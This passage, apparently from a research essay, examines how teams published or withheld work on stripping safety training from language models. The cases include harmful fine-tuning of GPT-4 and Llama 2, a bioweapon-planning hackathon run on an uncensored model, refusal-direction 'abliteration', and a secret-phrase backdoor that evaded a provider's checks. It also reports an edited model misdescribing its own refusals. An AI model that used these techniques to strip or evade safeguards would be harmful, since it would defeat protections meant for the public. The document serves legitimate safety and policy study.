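Qi et al. told OpenAI about the results before publishing. They recognised that OpenAI might add safeguards that could stop other researchers from reproducing the experiments, but considered this acceptable if it made the models safer. The paper does not mention formal notice to Meta, but its acknowledgements thank a Meta employee for comments on the draft, so at least one person there had seen it.

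### GPT-4 and notice to the provider

Unlike Meta, OpenAI could still fix its model after a warning. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested fine-tuning of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, in a red-teaming exercise (an authorised search for faults) with the company.

Researchers trained GPT-4, a closed model, on 340 harmful prompts with answers written by an uncensored version of Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model. On 59 test prompts, the share of answers that gave harmful help rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. One of the researchers judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one. GPT-4 lost no more than three percentage points on any of five tests of general ability. The team estimated that the whole process would cost less than $245, mostly for writing the prompts.

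The researchers also wrote 16 harder requests, on subjects such as theft, suicide and malware. The altered model answered ten directly and the other six after a few preparatory messages. The original GPT-4 refused those six even with the same preparation.

Zhan and colleagues never held the altered weights, so they could not publish or leak them, and OpenAI could withdraw access to the model at any time. Unlike the other teams, they had to decide only how much to publish about the method and data, and whether to tell OpenAI first. They described the method in detail, announced no release of the 340 examples, and reported their findings to OpenAI.

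OpenAI responded with safeguards, including a filter for harmful prompts. When the team repeated the procedure, the filter made it harder, but their own training examples still got through. A month later, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reported that OpenAI's filter blocked openly harmful datasets for GPT-4. Harmless datasets passed, and training on them raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. It is not clear whether the filter had improved because of Zhan and colleagues' report or handled the two sets of data differently.

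Qi and colleagues' experiments suggest that a provider could also screen training data with a language model and add safety examples to it. OpenAI's checks had not stopped any of their 100 harmful examples, but GPT-4 flagged every one when given the usage policy and asked to judge them. Mixing 100 examples of safe refusals into the same training run cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the original 1.8%.

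A provider can also test each customer's model before allowing its use. The team showed that an attacker could defeat this check by training the model to misbehave only when a prompt contained a secret phrase. The altered model scored 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% with the phrase added.

None of these measures is fully effective, but OpenAI could impose them all on every customer, whereas people who had downloaded Llama 2-Chat could ignore them.

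In a later policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote that open and closed models are on a relatively even footing once customers can fine-tune the closed ones. That fairly described how easily people could remove the refusals in 2023, but it understates how much more a closed model's provider can do afterwards. They do acknowledge that closed models may turn out to be easier to protect, though this might reduce customers' privacy, since the company would have to inspect their data.

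The three teams' decisions compare as follows.

| Item | Yang and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Published | Published | Published |
| Training data | No sign of release | Harmful examples withheld, obedience examples published | No release announced |
| Test questions | Some examples published | Gated access | Mostly drawn from AdvBench, which was public |
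| Code | No sign of release | Published | No release announced |
| Altered weights | No sign of release | Llama 2-Chat: not among the releases; GPT-3.5 Turbo: held by OpenAI | Held by OpenAI |
| Notice before publication | None mentioned | OpenAI | OpenAI |

### What the argument for openness supports

Yang and colleagues' argument combines two claims: that attackers could find the technique without help, and that defenders need to know about it.

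The first claim has good support. Several teams reached the same result within a month, and Qi and colleagues showed that ordinary fine-tuning could accidentally produce a weaker version of it. A published recipe could still help a less skilled attacker, who might otherwise give up after a failed attempt.

The second claim is about benefits, which are harder to measure. To show that a defence works, a researcher has to run the attack against it, which is difficult if the attack is described only vaguely. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) surveys the work that followed the October papers, and *SafeTuneBed* (2025) is a toolkit for comparing defences that developers apply before, during or after fine-tuning. The October papers were only partly responsible for this later work, but their detailed methods gave researchers something definite to test against.

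So far, the defences have not solved the problem. Almost two years later, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) still reported the same basic effect in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Much of the work also concerns closed models. The survey presents the typical attack as a customer uploading harmful data to a company, which does the training and can add protections. With open weights, an attacker would face only the defences that the developer built in before release, and Henderson and colleagues found no existing measure that could guarantee protection. Openness has therefore probably done more to help the companies that host models than to protect the open-weight models that Yang and colleagues cared about.

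Neither claim gives much reason to release a stripped model. To test a defence, a researcher applies it to the original model and then tries to remove the refusals. This requires a method, training data and a way to score the results, all of which SafeTuneBed standardises. Another team's stripped model is of little use for this because its refusals have already been removed.

Published weights would have some scientific value, because outsiders could check a team's ratings or study how the model had changed internally. But the low cost of the training, which made these results alarming, also makes this benefit small. A researcher who can follow the paper can make a similar model in about an hour of computing time, and a team can privately share its own copy with anyone who needs that exact model. Publishing the weights saves the most effort for people who could not carry out the training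 themselves.

The teams had little outside guidance on this. Henderson and colleagues had come across researchers who got past a model's safeguards and then published detailed instructions for cyberattacks and links to real malicious websites. They asked government agencies to consider issuing guidelines on releasing test prompts and data, and to support legal protection for researchers who do this work responsibly. They made no recommendation about releasing the weights of models whose safety training had been removed.

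## The 1918 influenza hackathon (2023): a public uncensored model as the test subject

In *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), from MIT and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested whether an uncensored model would help people plan to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. They used a variant that other people had already published, while the teams studying Llama 2-Chat at the same time, in October 2023, had to remove its refusals first.

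The variant was Spicyboros, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 that community developers had trained, for about $200, to answer any request frankly. Such variants had begun to appear within two days of Llama 2's release. The model had therefore lost its refusals before the researchers used it, but the paper's abstract describes it as one "that we tuned to remove safeguards". In the methods section, the researchers credit Spicyboros to its developers and describe training it further on virology papers.

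### Why the questions were openly malicious

Seventeen people from the Boston area took part in the hackathon, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, though none of the students specialised in virology. Each had one to three hours to find out whether someone could obtain the 1918 influenza virus for use as a weapon. They put their questions to the original Llama 2-Chat and the uncensored model side by side, used either answer to decide what to ask next, and searched the web when they needed a paper or other source. The paper calls the original model "Base", although it was the chat model with Meta's safety training.

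The organisers told participants to make their pretended malicious intentions as obvious as possible. Gopal and colleagues wanted to learn about future models with much better safety training, which would refuse any dangerous request, however innocently worded. Llama 2-Chat could not do that, but it reliably refused people who announced that they were terrorists. If participants asked only openly malicious questions, the original model would behave roughly like a well-protected future model, and the uncensored one like that future model with its protection removed.

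This is a reasonable way to imitate perfect refusals, but it creates much of the contrast between the two models, because participants who are allowed to ask only the questions that Llama 2-Chat is best at refusing will find it unhelpful. A real attacker could lie, as one participant did, using a cover story that the uncensored model had suggested to get past the original model's refusals.

The team chose the 1918 influenza virus so that the experiment itself would not be dangerous. Despite the virus's terrible history, they judged it unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today, and they wrote that using a more credible threat would have been "recklessly irresponsible".

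To score the results, the researchers privately worked out several routes to the virus from online resources and scientific publications, and listed the key information each step required. They then checked the participants' chat logs against the list.

### What the participants obtained

Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instructions closely and asked only openly malicious questions. The original model almost always refused. An early refusal often made it refuse later questions, even ones that were not openly malicious. The uncensored model nearly always tried to answer, though it often began with a remark about ethics or the law. A phrase-matching test like the one used on AdvBench might have counted some of those answers as refusals.

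No participant obtained enough information to complete any of the routes. The authors judged that one came very close and may have failed only because the model gave inadequate or misleading information at a critical point. Several others learned that the project would be feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills. All but one participant reported that the uncensored model was much more helpful than the original.

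The authors then tested the model themselves by asking directly for each key piece of information that participants had missed. The model could provide it every time, given the right question. They also reported that it could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its false answers. A beginner would not know which questions to ask or which answers to ignore. These tests therefore show what an expert could get from the model, while the hackathon is better evidence of how much it helped non-experts, who lost a lot of time to its made-up answers.

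### What the team added and held back

Gopal and colleagues spent about $20 using LoRA to train Spicyboros on publicly available virology papers. According to the second version of the paper, the training did not appreciably improve the model.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| General uncensored model | Already public |
| Model with virology training | No statement about release |
| Virology dataset | Described as public academic papers, with no release mentioned |
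| Example questions and answers | A selection published |
| Full chat logs | Withheld, with a larger selection available on request |
| List of key information | Redacted |

The list of key information was probably the most sensitive item. Spicyboros and the virology papers were already public, but the facts an attacker would need were scattered until the researchers put them in order. Their diagram of the routes shows how many participants found each piece of information but hides what it was. The earlier studies of refusals had no such list, because a team can count refusals without working out the correct answers. Testing whether a model can competently help with something dangerous requires an answer key, which may be more useful to an attacker than the model.

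Because of the redaction, readers cannot judge for themselves how close the most successful participant came. The extra chat logs might help, and the corresponding author considers requests for them from people with "legitimate interests" case by case. The arrangements for RefusalBench and for Qi and colleagues' test questions are similar, but these logs contain the model's answers as well as the questions.

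The paper does not say whether the team released, kept or deleted the virology-trained model. Its information hazard policy, a short statement about material that could cause harm, covers the model's answers and the chat logs but not the weights. The team probably kept the model private, since they handled everything else carefully. MIT's institutional review board classed the work as exempt, but such boards exist mainly to protect study participants, so the exemption offers little guidance on what should happen to a model afterwards.

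### The missing internet-only group

Nobody at the hackathon attempted the task with the internet alone. The essay *Propaganda or Science* (2023), which examines the evidence that open-weight models increase the risk of bioterrorism, treats this as the study's central flaw. It argues that a model is dangerous only if it provides information that people cannot easily get from textbooks, videos or a search engine, and only if lacking that information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. If the main obstacle is equipment or practical skill, a better-informed attacker is not much closer to succeeding.

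The hackathon did not test either requirement. The authors had compiled their list from published sources, so experts could find the information without a language model. It was unclear how much of it a beginner could find in three hours with a search engine. Participants also had both models and the web at once, so it is difficult to say how much of anyone's progress came from the uncensored model.

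A SecureBio colleague of the authors raised a similar point in a personal blog post, *Public Weights?* (2023). He thought it was unclear whether the paper was claiming that publishing weights lets other people remove the safeguards, or that current models already help someone cause a pandemic once the safeguards are gone. He found the first claim well supported and wanted a control group without language models to test the second. He guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse, but a prediction market gave that only a 17% chance. He added that even this comparison would be imperfect, because a determined person has more than a few hours and could take a biology class or pay an expert.

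In an online discussion, one of the paper's authors accepted much of the criticism. The team had considered a search-engine control before the experiment and decided against it, and the author agreed that including one would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The author also conceded that the study could not support the claim that current open-weight models significantly increase the risk from non-experts. The team was discussing whether to add a control group afterwards. This was still possible because the paper had left out most details of the routes, which also reduced the risk of misuse.

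The author stood by the paper's main conclusion, which concerned future models. Another author likewise said that the central claim had never been that Llama 2 was more useful to an attacker than a search engine. *Propaganda or Science* had already objected that, if the conclusion depends on what future models can do, an experiment on a current one contributes little. The first of these two authors called this a fair criticism but thought that a demonstration made the danger clearer to policymakers than a purely theoretical argument would have.

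The hackathon may be persuasive as a demonstration, but it is not good evidence that the model increases biological risk. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of existing research, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argue that assessing this risk requires both a sound account of how a model would increase it and a robust method of testing that account. The hackathon had a plausible account, in which the model acts as a patient tutor with broad knowledge, but lacked the comparison needed to test it.

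The essay also objected to the paper's treatment of the virology training. Critics of the first version had pointed out that any dangerous answers might come from the added papers rather than from Llama 2. The second version then stated that the training had made no appreciable difference. This may well be correct, since $20 buys very little training for a model of that size, but the paper reported no experiment comparing Spicyboros before and after the training.

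### A randomised trial in the laboratory

The disagreement was partly about the lab work that follows planning. The author who defended the paper expected a language model to be most useful at this stage, answering questions that a student would otherwise ask a more experienced colleague. Sceptics replied that practical skill was the main barrier and that instructions could not supply it.

More than two years later, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much stronger experiment on that later stage. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use language models and the internet, while the other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory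 tasks, three of which formed a core sequence modelling the production of a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial therefore can't rule out either a serious disadvantage or a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected.

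Other results somewhat favored the language-model group, which did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The language-model group also reached that goal about six days sooner, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

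The cell-growing result also shows why the hackathon's lack of an internet-only comparison group matters. If Hong and colleagues had studied only the language-model group, they could have reported that more than two-thirds of beginners learned a demanding laboratory technique with an AI tutor. But most beginners in the internet group learned it too.

The trial does not supply the missing control group for the 2023 study, because it tested a different kind of work. Its participants did physical work with materials that the organisers provided, whereas those at the hackathon looked for information and made plans. The trial's participants used commercial models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. Those classifiers are filters separate from a model's trained refusals, and the trial did not compare a model before and after its refusals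 were removed. It also tested mid-2025 models, which are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

They stated more clearly than the hackathon team who approved publication. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised it. The board was not fully independent, because two of the study's funders each had a representative on it, but the researchers did not make the decision alone.

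### Removing refusals and adding knowledge

Because Gopal and colleagues started from Spicyboros, they did not have to create a new general-purpose stripped model, as the BadLlama team had. Anyone who stole their copy of Spicyboros would have gained nothing they could not already download. Other researchers could also run the same public model, which was not possible with BadLlama.

One drawback of this approach is that researchers have to accept whatever quality the community has produced. The BadLlama ratings suggest that a public variant can be noticeably less helpful than one a research team might make, so a test on the public variant may understate what removing the refusals makes possible. Another drawback is that naming the variant directs readers to it, although Spicyboros was already on Hugging Face.

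Removing refusals makes a model willing to use what it already knows, while the virology training was meant to give it knowledge or skill it lacked. If such training succeeds, the resulting model may be more dangerous than any public one, so the existence of an uncensored variant no longer shows that releasing the specialist model would be harmless. Before deciding whether to publish the weights, a team needs to compare the specialist model with the uncensored variant it started from, on the specialist subject. Comparing it only with the original chat model, as the hackathon did, mixes the effects of removing refusals with those of the specialist training.

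The specialist training apparently added nothing here, which would make the marginal risk of releasing the model small. *Propaganda or Science* inferred that if fine-tuning on virology papers does so little, a developer could leave virology out of a model's original training and publish the weights safely. But a single failed $20 attempt is weak evidence of what a larger effort would achieve, such as OpenAI's later biology fine-tuning of one of its own models. Llama 2's pretraining data may also have included similar papers, in which case the experiment did not test a model that lacked the knowledge.

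Gopal and colleagues thought that under the EU's AI Act, as then proposed, a person who tuned and released an uncensored model would probably be liable if a terrorist used it to cause a pandemic, but the original developer would not. They considered this unreasonable once it was clear how easily anyone could modify the largest open models. They proposed that developers who publish weights, or fail to keep them secure, be liable for catastrophic damage regardless of who caused it. These developers would also have to carry insurance, with premiums based on what tests showed a model could do, so a developer releasing a model with no dangerous biological ability would pay little. One critic replied that the requirement would amount to a ban on open release, because few developers could afford the liability.

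## The refusal-direction paper and Badllama 3 (2024): public method, weights on request

Fine-tuning away a model's refusals requires a set of harmful questions with answers, which is one reason the Llama 2-Chat researchers withheld their dataset in 2023. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, who were studying how refusal works inside language models, found a method that doesn't need the answers. They described it in an online post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on 27 April 2024. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, followed on 17 June, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted it later that year.

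Palisade Research, the organisation of one of the BadLlama authors, tested the new method against fine-tuning in *Badllama 3*, which Volkov published on 1 July. By the end of 2024, Palisade had dropped the 2023 policy of withholding everything and was offering researchers the models it had stripped of safety training on request.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues set out to trace the parts of a model that produce refusals, not to remove refusals. They found only a rough outline and learned little from it. They then looked for a simpler pattern in the model's overall activity.

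As a model processes a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A direction is a pattern of higher and lower values across such a list, and a model can represent an idea by how strongly that pattern is present. The researchers averaged a model's activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, then used the difference between the two averages to identify a direction linked to refusal.

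To test the link, they suppressed the direction, and the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it to the activations for harmless requests, the models began refusing those. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that the subject could be used maliciously. Suppressing the direction might have stopped refusals simply by damaging the model, but damage would not explain why adding it produces them.

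Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all 13 chat models they tested. The models had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and 01.AI's Yi. The team could also make the change permanent, without retraining, by editing the weights so that the model no longer produced the pattern. This edit is the basis of the method for removing refusals that community developers later called abliteration.

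Volkov later used HarmBench to test edited Llama 3 models that the team had supplied. Suppressing one direction had removed most, but not all, of their refusals. Excluding copyright, which HarmBench scores differently, the 8-billion-parameter model attempted 86–98% of the requests in each category, up from 0–23% before the edit. The 70-billion-parameter model attempted 80–100%, up from 6–40%.

The direction seems to exist before safety training. In the four base models that Arditi and colleagues checked, it appeared much more in activations on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The researchers suggest that safety training connects an existing representation to refusal rather than building a new one. This would fit Qi and colleagues' conclusion that safety training makes relatively superficial changes.

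The direction's meaning is less certain. The team called it the refusal direction for convenience, but acknowledged that it might represent "harm", "danger" or something with no simple description. They regarded the paper as proof that such a direction exists, rather than a careful study of how best to find it, and warned that the result might not hold for larger or proprietary models.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports several distinct refusal directions, which produce different styles of refusal. But steering a model along any of them has much the same effect on how often it refuses. The original single-direction account was probably too simple as a description of the model's internal workings, but accurate enough for someone who only wanted to turn refusals off.

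### Side effects

Removing refusals would be of little use if it also left a model confused, so Arditi and colleagues compared the edited and original models on standard tests. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family. ARC contains school science questions, GSM8K contains multi-step mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception.

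| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The changes on the first three tests are small and go in both directions. TruthfulQA scores fell for all five models, so the edit probably did slightly harm performance on that test. The researchers used several measures of coherence because they considered every available one flawed.

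They also looked at individual answers from the edited Llama 3 8B. Its answers to harmless requests were almost indistinguishable from the original model's, and often identical. The edited model could still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to repeat it, so the edit did not stop refusals by blocking their usual wording.

However, the model still described its behaviour as it had been before the modification. Asked which of five requests it would accept, it chose a detective story and a list of sights in Paris and rejected the other three, just as the original model had. It said it would reject one of these, a request for petrol bomb instructions, because it was a factual question rather than a creative one, which makes no sense as a reason to refuse. Anyone checking a downloaded model has to send it test requests, because asking whether it would refuse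 them may give the wrong answer.

One of the 2023 researchers also applied the method to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70b Agents* (Lermen et al., 2024) reported that the edited models could complete harmful tasks such as bribing officials and writing phishing messages. But the original Llama 3.1 models already attempted most of the harmful tasks in the test, because their safety training had not carried over well to agents. Removing the refusals therefore made less difference for agents of that generation than for a chatbot.

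### What Arditi and colleagues published, and why

The April post explained the method in full, including the permanent edit to the weights, and linked to an online notebook of code that readers could run. In an ethics section, the authors discussed whether publishing a new way to remove refusals was a net benefit. They gave three reasons why they thought it introduced no new risk: cheap fine-tuning could already do the same thing, theirs was not the first such method, and the base versions of all the models they studied were public and had no safety training. They hoped the result would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and encourage more robust safety training.

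The third reason is the weakest because base models follow instructions poorly, as the 2023 teams had pointed out. An abliterated chat model keeps the ability to follow instructions that its developer trained into it.

The refusal-direction paper was slightly more cautious. It said the method ["marginally lowers the bar for jailbreaking open-source model weights"], but its authors did not believe it substantially changed the risk of releasing models openly. They put the cost of editing a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5, and thought the danger from current models might be relatively low but could become significant as models improved.

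Arditi and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning, the older approach. They removed the refusals from Llama 3 8B by training a LoRA adapter on 243 harmful instructions with answers, which took about ten minutes on one processor. They observed that making a good set of harmful answers took a fair amount of work, whereas their own method needed only the instructions. Lists of such instructions, including AdvBench, had been public since 2023.

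Qi and colleagues' code added little without the harmful examples they withheld. The refusal-direction method didn't depend on withheld data, so a notebook demonstrating it was much closer to a complete tool.

Arditi and colleagues also printed sample answers from edited models, including a blackmail message and a blog post making light of stalking. The April post showed the very general opening of an answer about making a bomb. There is no sign that they published any edited weights, though they gave some to Palisade. Keeping the weights private made little difference to misuse once the method and a demonstration were public.

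### From the post to abliteration

Other researchers had worked with directions of this kind before Arditi and colleagues, who added an account of that research to the post on 28 April after a discussion with readers. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found directions linked to harmfulness and used one to make the model Vicuna refuse more often. Another 2023 study, by a researcher who later joined the refusal-direction paper, extracted a refusal direction, but steering with it did not get past refusals in free-form answers. The April post contributed a version that did get past them, along with tests on many models and the permanent edit.

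Community developers adopted the method quickly. Meta had released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, and Volkov records that a high-quality public version of the 70-billion-parameter model without its refusals appeared 20 days later, which would be around 8 May, eleven days after the post. The developer described the model as "abliterated", apparently a blend of "ablated" and "obliterated". By 11 May, a follow-up post had described applying the method to a Llama 3 70B agent. All this happened more than a month before the paper came out, so the method spread through the post and its notebook.

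Volkov cites the 20 days as evidence that open-weight models lose their safety training within days. This is good evidence of speed, but it doesn't show what the community would have done without help, because the developer used a technique that researchers had published less than two weeks earlier. It is also unclear how Volkov judged the model's quality, or whether less polished versions appeared sooner.

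In a later review of the post, Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, wrote that he had originally considered publication clearly fine. He had reasoned that anyone who seriously wanted an unrestricted model would fine-tune one, and that a single such person could share it with everyone else. By the time of the review, Hugging Face hosted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads. "I was wrong on that one", he wrote, explaining that there had been real demand for an easier method. He guessed that the main attraction was low cost, and that software and tutorials written by other people had also helped.

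Nanda still thought open models without refusals would have been available anyway. He guessed the paper had made little difference to that, had perhaps made people more aware of how fragile the safeguards were, and had mattered most for its influence on research.

Both of his conclusions can be right. Uncensored variants had existed since 2023, so the paper did not introduce them, but it probably increased the number of people who could make them. The ethics statements focused more on whether refusals could already be removed than on how many more people would remove them once the work became easier.

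It is hard to say how much harm followed from that. Many of the 5,000 models may be near-duplicates, or versions of models that someone would otherwise have fine-tuned. But CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that the abliterated open-weight models in a pilot benchmark on terrorism had almost no guardrails.

### Badllama 3

Palisade already knew that a model's refusals could be removed, and *Badllama 3* examined how little effort it took. Volkov compared three methods on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The first was the kind of LoRA used in the 2023 study of Llama 2-Chat 70B. The second, representation fine-tuning or ReFT, trains a small correction to the model's activations without changing its weights, and has 10 to 30 times fewer parameters to train than LoRA. The third was the refusal-direction method.

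With LoRA, removing safety training from the smaller model took five minutes on one processor and cost less than $0.50. The larger model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. The smaller model could also be stripped of its safety training in half an hour on a free online service. Volkov reported that the faster methods took one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. These are a fifth and two-thirds of the LoRA times, although he describes the faster methods as three to five times faster overall.

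These costs cover computing time only. The fine-tuning used the private datasets from the two 2023 studies, which Volkov calls proprietary. He disclosed that BadLlama's had about 18,000 low-quality question-and-answer pairs and the 70B study's had about 5,000 better ones. Lermen and colleagues' $200 budget had also covered generating the data, so the fall to $2.50 overstates how much cheaper the whole job had become. An outsider would have had to make or find a dataset first, though Yang and colleagues had succeeded with 100 examples.

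Volkov also describes a longer trend, in which the computing needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is weak because he extrapolated it from the training of Alpaca, a 2023 project that taught a base model to follow instructions and had no safety training to remove. Part of the later fall comes from better base models. Volkov compared models with similar MMLU scores, and by 2024 a model with 8 billion parameters could match an earlier one with 65 billion. The trend is clearly downward, but the figures combine progress in removing refusals with progress in making small models capable.

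The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that each version of Llama 3 70B attempted.

| Category | Original | LoRA | ReFT | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 7% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Cybercrime | 39% | 100% | 81% | 99% |
| Harassment | 8% | 100% | 88% | 80% |
| General harm | 9% | 91% | 77% | 91% |
| Illegal activities | 6% | 97% | 95% | 88% |
| Misinformation | 40% | 94% | 78% | 97% |
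| Copyright | 33% | 32% | 1% | 38% |

The original model attempted about two-fifths of the requests on cybercrime and misinformation, so its safety training was very uneven. All three methods removed most of the remaining refusals. LoRA and the refusal direction were about equally effective, and ReFT was somewhat weaker on this model, but not on the smaller one.

A success in the copyright row requires the model to reproduce the protected text correctly, so removing refusals could not help with text the model had not memorised. The fall to 1% with ReFT may mean that this training disrupted the model's recall of long passages, but Volkov did not investigate the cause.

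He concluded that the methods did not compromise performance, and most of the scores support this, with mathematics the main exception. On a shortened version of GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 76% to 68% with LoRA, and the larger model fell from 92% to 84% with ReFT. Abliteration, the refusal-direction edit, lowered the smaller model's score by about five points and barely changed the larger one's. These short tests are approximate, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but every mathematics score fell after either form of fine-tuning. Someone who wanted a stripped model that could still reason well therefore had some reason to prefer abliteration.

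Volkov also did not measure the quality of the harmful answers. He said they looked reasonable to the naked eye, and planned a second version of the paper for August 2024 with quality comparisons and reproducible evaluations. He also planned to release the models' complete answers to HarmBench, which would have been a marked change from the earlier studies because that benchmark includes requests about chemical and biological weapons. In the July version he printed only the opening words of three answers about staging an accident.

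### Private sharing between research teams

For the refusal-direction results, Volkov tested the original team's edited weights, which he said he obtained in private correspondence. He ran the method himself only to estimate how long it took. Using the team's weights ruled out mistakes in copying the method as a cause of poor scores, but it did not show whether an outsider following the published description would do equally well. He listed making his own version among his next steps.

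Neither team has published the terms of the exchange, such as whether Palisade could pass the weights on. On its page for *Badllama-3-8B*, Palisade Research offers what it calls its best-performing model, built with the refusal-direction method. The file's label suggests that the model came from Arditi and colleagues. If so, people who applied to Palisade could receive a model that Arditi's team had not released itself.

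The consequences were small here because anyone could make a similar model from the public notebook. The arrangement would matter more for a model that was hard to reproduce. A team that shares weights privately relies on the recipient to keep them secure and to judge well who else should have them. A written agreement on how the recipient may store and share the weights would take little effort.

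### From withholding to gated access

Palisade Research set out its new policy most clearly on the Hugging Face page for a later model, *Badllama-3.1-8B*, which was online by December 2024. The page offered several forms of Llama 3.1 8B with the safety training removed, including a separate LoRA adapter. Visitors had to agree to share contact details before seeing the files. They also had to email the authors to request research access, because Palisade said it did not review requests made through Hugging Face.

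| Item | Arditi and colleagues | Badllama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Published in full | Techniques described |
| Code | Demonstration published | Evaluation code planned |
| Training data | No harmful answers needed | Withheld |
| Stripped weights | Shared privately | Available to approved researchers |
| Sample answers | Published | Opening words only |

Palisade did not define research access. Its page gives contact details but no criteria, list of eligible institutions or licence terms, and does not identify who decides. A journalist, or a student without a university email address, could not have told from the page whether it was worth applying. Qi and colleagues set clearer terms for access to their test questions.

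In November 2025, the page for the Llama 3 8B model still had the same instruction to email the authors. Palisade had also removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and mentioned a tested version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the largest in that family. There is no public record of how many people applied or how many Palisade approved.

Palisade gave no reason for the change, and Volkov did not discuss the release of weights in his paper. The most likely explanation is that there was less reason to withhold them. BadLlama had been better than its main public rival in 2023, but by the end of 2024 an abliterated Llama 3 70B had been public for more than six months. Palisade may also have wanted other researchers to check its work, which they could not do with BadLlama. Or it may have wanted a better demonstration for policymakers. Palisade describes itself as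 a nonprofit that raises their awareness of AI risks, and a model that people can examine makes a better demonstration than a table of results. These are guesses, and all three could be true.

### What the gate protects

Restricting access to a model's weights can stop only people who would otherwise download that particular model. Someone with modest technical skill could follow the public notebook or fine-tune a copy of Llama 3 for a few dollars, and someone without that skill could download an abliterated version. Palisade's restrictions on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models therefore probably prevented very little direct misuse, and no misuse by people who replicated the work.

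Sharing the weights only on request may have kept somewhat better models from the public, as with BadLlama in 2023, but nobody has compared Palisade's models with the abliterated ones that were already public. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model is unlikely to have been better, since Palisade itself described it as a preview with minimal testing. Restricting access makes more sense for the 405-billion-parameter model. Editing and checking a model of that size takes far more computing power, so fewer people would have made their own. But few people could run it either, and those who could would usually have had the means to remove its safety training themselves.

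Giving out weights only on request is most useful just after a new model comes out. For Llama 3 70B, the first good public version without refusals appeared about 20 days after Meta's release. A research team that published its stripped model on the first day would have given people something they could not easily get elsewhere. By November 2024, when Palisade last updated its Llama 3 collection, the same release would have added almost nothing. A team could therefore reasonably relax its restrictions as public versions catch up, though Palisade has not described its policy in those terms.

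Requiring people to request the weights does let Palisade keep a record of who has its models, and means Palisade isn't the direct source if a stranger misuses one. Neither benefit lasts once an approved user copies the files, because nothing technical stops that person from sharing them. The requirement also makes the models harder to get for casual users, who might prefer a research group's version to an unknown developer's.

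Requiring people to request the weights also makes it harder for outsiders to check the research. Hugging Face showed no downloads of the Llama 3.1 8B model in the month before December 2024. This might mean that Palisade was turning people away, that few people had asked, or that most had found what they wanted elsewhere. Palisade published no criteria or figures for access requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the requirement screened users or discouraged them from asking.

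## OpenAI, FAR.AI and Jinx (2025): models withheld, tools released, models released

In the summer of 2025, three groups removed refusals from open-weight models but released different things. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, released software for removing refusals and measuring the effect. OpenAI made versions of its own model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as it could, and published the test scores but not the models. Two researchers, Jiahao Zhao and Liwei Dong, released their modified models under the name Jinx and recommended them for AI safety research.

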